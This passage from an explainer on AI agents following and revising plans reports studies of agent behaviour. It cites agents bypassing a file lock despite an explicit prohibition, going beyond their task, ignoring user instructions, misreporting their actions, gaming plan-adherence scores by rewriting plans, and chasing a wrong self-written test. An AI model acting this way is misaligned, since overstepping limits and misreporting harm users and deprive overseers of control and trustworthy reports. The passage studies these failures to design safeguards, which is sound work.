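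Unlike the all-or-nothing rule, this score gives credit for partial compliance. If an agent finds the code, patches it and stops, C and O are both 0.5 and F is 1, so the score is 0.63. If it completes all four phases in order but also runs the project's existing tests, F falls to 0.8 and the score is 0.93. Running those tests is good practice, so a lower score does not always mean worse work.

The four models behaved differently under the standard plan. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but added others. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Compliance scores were significantly higher on fixed bugs than on unfixed ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for GPT-5 mini or DeepSeek-V3.

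Reminders helped all four models fix more bugs. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan loses influence as the model's context fills with files, error messages and its own earlier reasoning. However, only DeepSeek-V3 followed its plan noticeably better when reminded. The other models may have benefited because the reminders brought them back from side issues, such as exploring unrelated folders. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a more selective method: watching for signs of trouble, such as an agent patching code before it has located the bug, and advising the agent only when they appear.

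All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan, but an incomplete plan did more harm than none. With no plan at all, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small usually fell back on a routine they had learned in training, which often included reproducing the bug. They did this less consistently when the plan covered everything except reproduction, as if the omission were an instruction. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out the final check, because it submitted faulty patches that it would otherwise have tested and corrected. (DeepSeek-R1 did worst of all, but largely because it began sending its tools badly formed commands.)

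Users can cause the same problem when they edit a plan. Participants in He and colleagues' study probably did so by deleting steps. If the furniture company's owner deletes "check that every order has moved across" because it seems obvious, the agent may skip a check it would have made without any plan.

A good plan can also hurt an agent's performance. In 31 cases, a model consistently fixed a bug without the plan but not with it. In such cases that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent wrote a test to reproduce the bug, got the test wrong and then kept changing its patch to pass it. With no plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The models may have memorized some of these fixes from their training data, but an agent that notices its test is wrong should still stop trying to pass it.

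### Drift and justified change

Neither study's score distinguishes between careless and sensible departures from the plan. An agent that forgets to wash a mug performs the same actions as one that skips the washing because the mug is already clean.

Armies expect subordinates to depart from a plan that no longer serves its purpose, which some of Shattuck's company commanders failed to do. American doctrine, in The Lightning Press' *ADRP 6-0 Mission Command (2012)*, assumes that most plans must change rapidly during execution and that subordinates will adapt them to achieve the commander's intent. Lone Sentry's *WW2 German Tactical Doctrine*, a wartime account, describes stricter conditions for changing the mission itself. An officer could change it only if the mission had become impossible, and he had to choose a substitute that served the overall plan, take full responsibility and notify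 the next higher commander at once.

An agent is justified in departing from its stated plan if events have made the plan unsuitable and the new action both serves the user's purpose and stays within what the user has permitted. Any other departure is drift, even if it turns out well.

Permission has to be a separate condition because an agent can use the purpose to justify almost anything. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) describes a test in which a coding agent must edit a particular file to finish its task but finds the file locked. Unlocking it would serve the purpose, but somebody may have locked it for a reason. When the project's written instructions explicitly prohibited bypassing such locks, two of the three models stopped, but Kimi K3 continued. A restatement tests whether an agent understands an instruction, not whether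 it is willing to comply. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which covers 20,574 real sessions, reports that agents sometimes ignored explicit instructions even after repeated complaints.

Stating an agent's limits helps keep it within its task. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code harmless tasks with and without a statement of what it was authorised to do. It went beyond its task in 17.1 percent of the runs without the statement and in none of the runs with it. A plan is therefore safer if it lists what the agent will leave alone as well as what it will change.

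*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a fairer way to score changes of plan. One language model judges whether the agent followed its current plan, including any revisions, and another judges whether a revised plan deals with whatever prompted the change. An agent is not marked down for revising its plan openly and following the new version.

With this method, an agent could score perfectly on adherence by repeatedly rewriting its plan to fit what it had just done, so someone also has to compare the latest plan with the one the user approved. The agent's own report is not enough for this, since in 10 percent of the complaints Mittal and colleagues collected, the agent had misreported its actions. A log of what it did to the files or database is better evidence.

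### When the agent should brief again

If an agent asked about every change, the owner would soon stop reading. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, gives a useful way to think about the cost. In his model, an agent whose plan has failed can repair it, write a new one, or give up and perhaps hand the problem to a person. Each changed action carries a price, because other people have relied on the old plan, for instance by approving it. Repair is better than a new plan when

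σ × (D_new − D_repair) > Δ + c_repair − c_new

where σ is the price of each changed action, D is the number of actions that change, Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is than a new one, and c is the cost of producing each plan.

Suppose that a repair would change two steps of the owner's plan and a new plan would change eight. The agent can produce either in seconds, but the new plan would save her ten minutes of work later. The repair is better if checking each changed step takes her more than 1 minute 40 seconds. These numbers are invented, and Tewari lets developers decide how heavily to penalize each change. He shows that when new plans take no effort to produce, the only reason to keep the old plan is that other people rely on it. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) tested disrupted travel plans and found that local repairs tend to make fewer changes than planning again from the beginning.

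A sensible rule is to brief again when a change affects something the user decided or would expect to decide. That includes the purpose, the limits of the agent's authority, the cost, anything irreversible, and any step the user corrected in the original plan. The agent can settle other details itself, as Magentic-UI does when it replans within a step. Applied to the customer records, the rule might work like this:

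| What happens | Kind of departure | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The database rejects a bulk merge, so the agent merges the pairs one at a time | Justified | Carry on, and mention it in the final report |
| Sixty of the older records have unpaid invoices that the agent can't move | Justified, if it leaves those records alone | Brief again before deleting any of the sixty |
| The agent forgets to check the spelling of the addresses | Drift | Go back and check it, without a new brief |
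| The agent starts reformatting telephone numbers as well | Drift | Stop, report the changes and offer to undo them |
| The agent learns that the company has cancelled the catalogue | None yet | Stop, and confirm what the owner now wants |

In the last case the agent needs a new confirmation brief, because the purpose has changed. A short backbrief is enough for the unpaid invoices.

The telephone numbers need more attention than the forgotten spelling check because the agent has changed something. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) makes a similar distinction. If a drifting agent has only read things, it can return to an earlier point and try again, though it may need a note of what misled it. If it has changed anything, it must also reverse or compensate for each change.

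How much of the plan the user needs to reread depends on how the steps are connected. Tewari calculates that if each step of a ten-step plan depends on the one before, a failure at a random step puts an average of 5.5 steps in doubt, including the one that failed. If the steps are independent, only the failed step is in doubt. The sixty unpaid invoices do not affect the other 280 pairs, so the agent can keep merging those while it waits for an answer.

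Developers don't have to rely on the agent to stop. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), a stage of the work can start only if the document from the previous stage has the required status. A program could similarly cancel the owner's approval of any step that the agent rewrites, and block that step until she approves it again. This would cause delays when she is away, so it suits deletions and payments better than spelling corrections.

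The second brief can be much shorter than the first:

> I have merged 280 of the 340 pairs. In the other 60, the older record has unpaid invoices that I can't move. I suggest keeping both records for those customers and marking them for you to check. The rest of the plan is unchanged.
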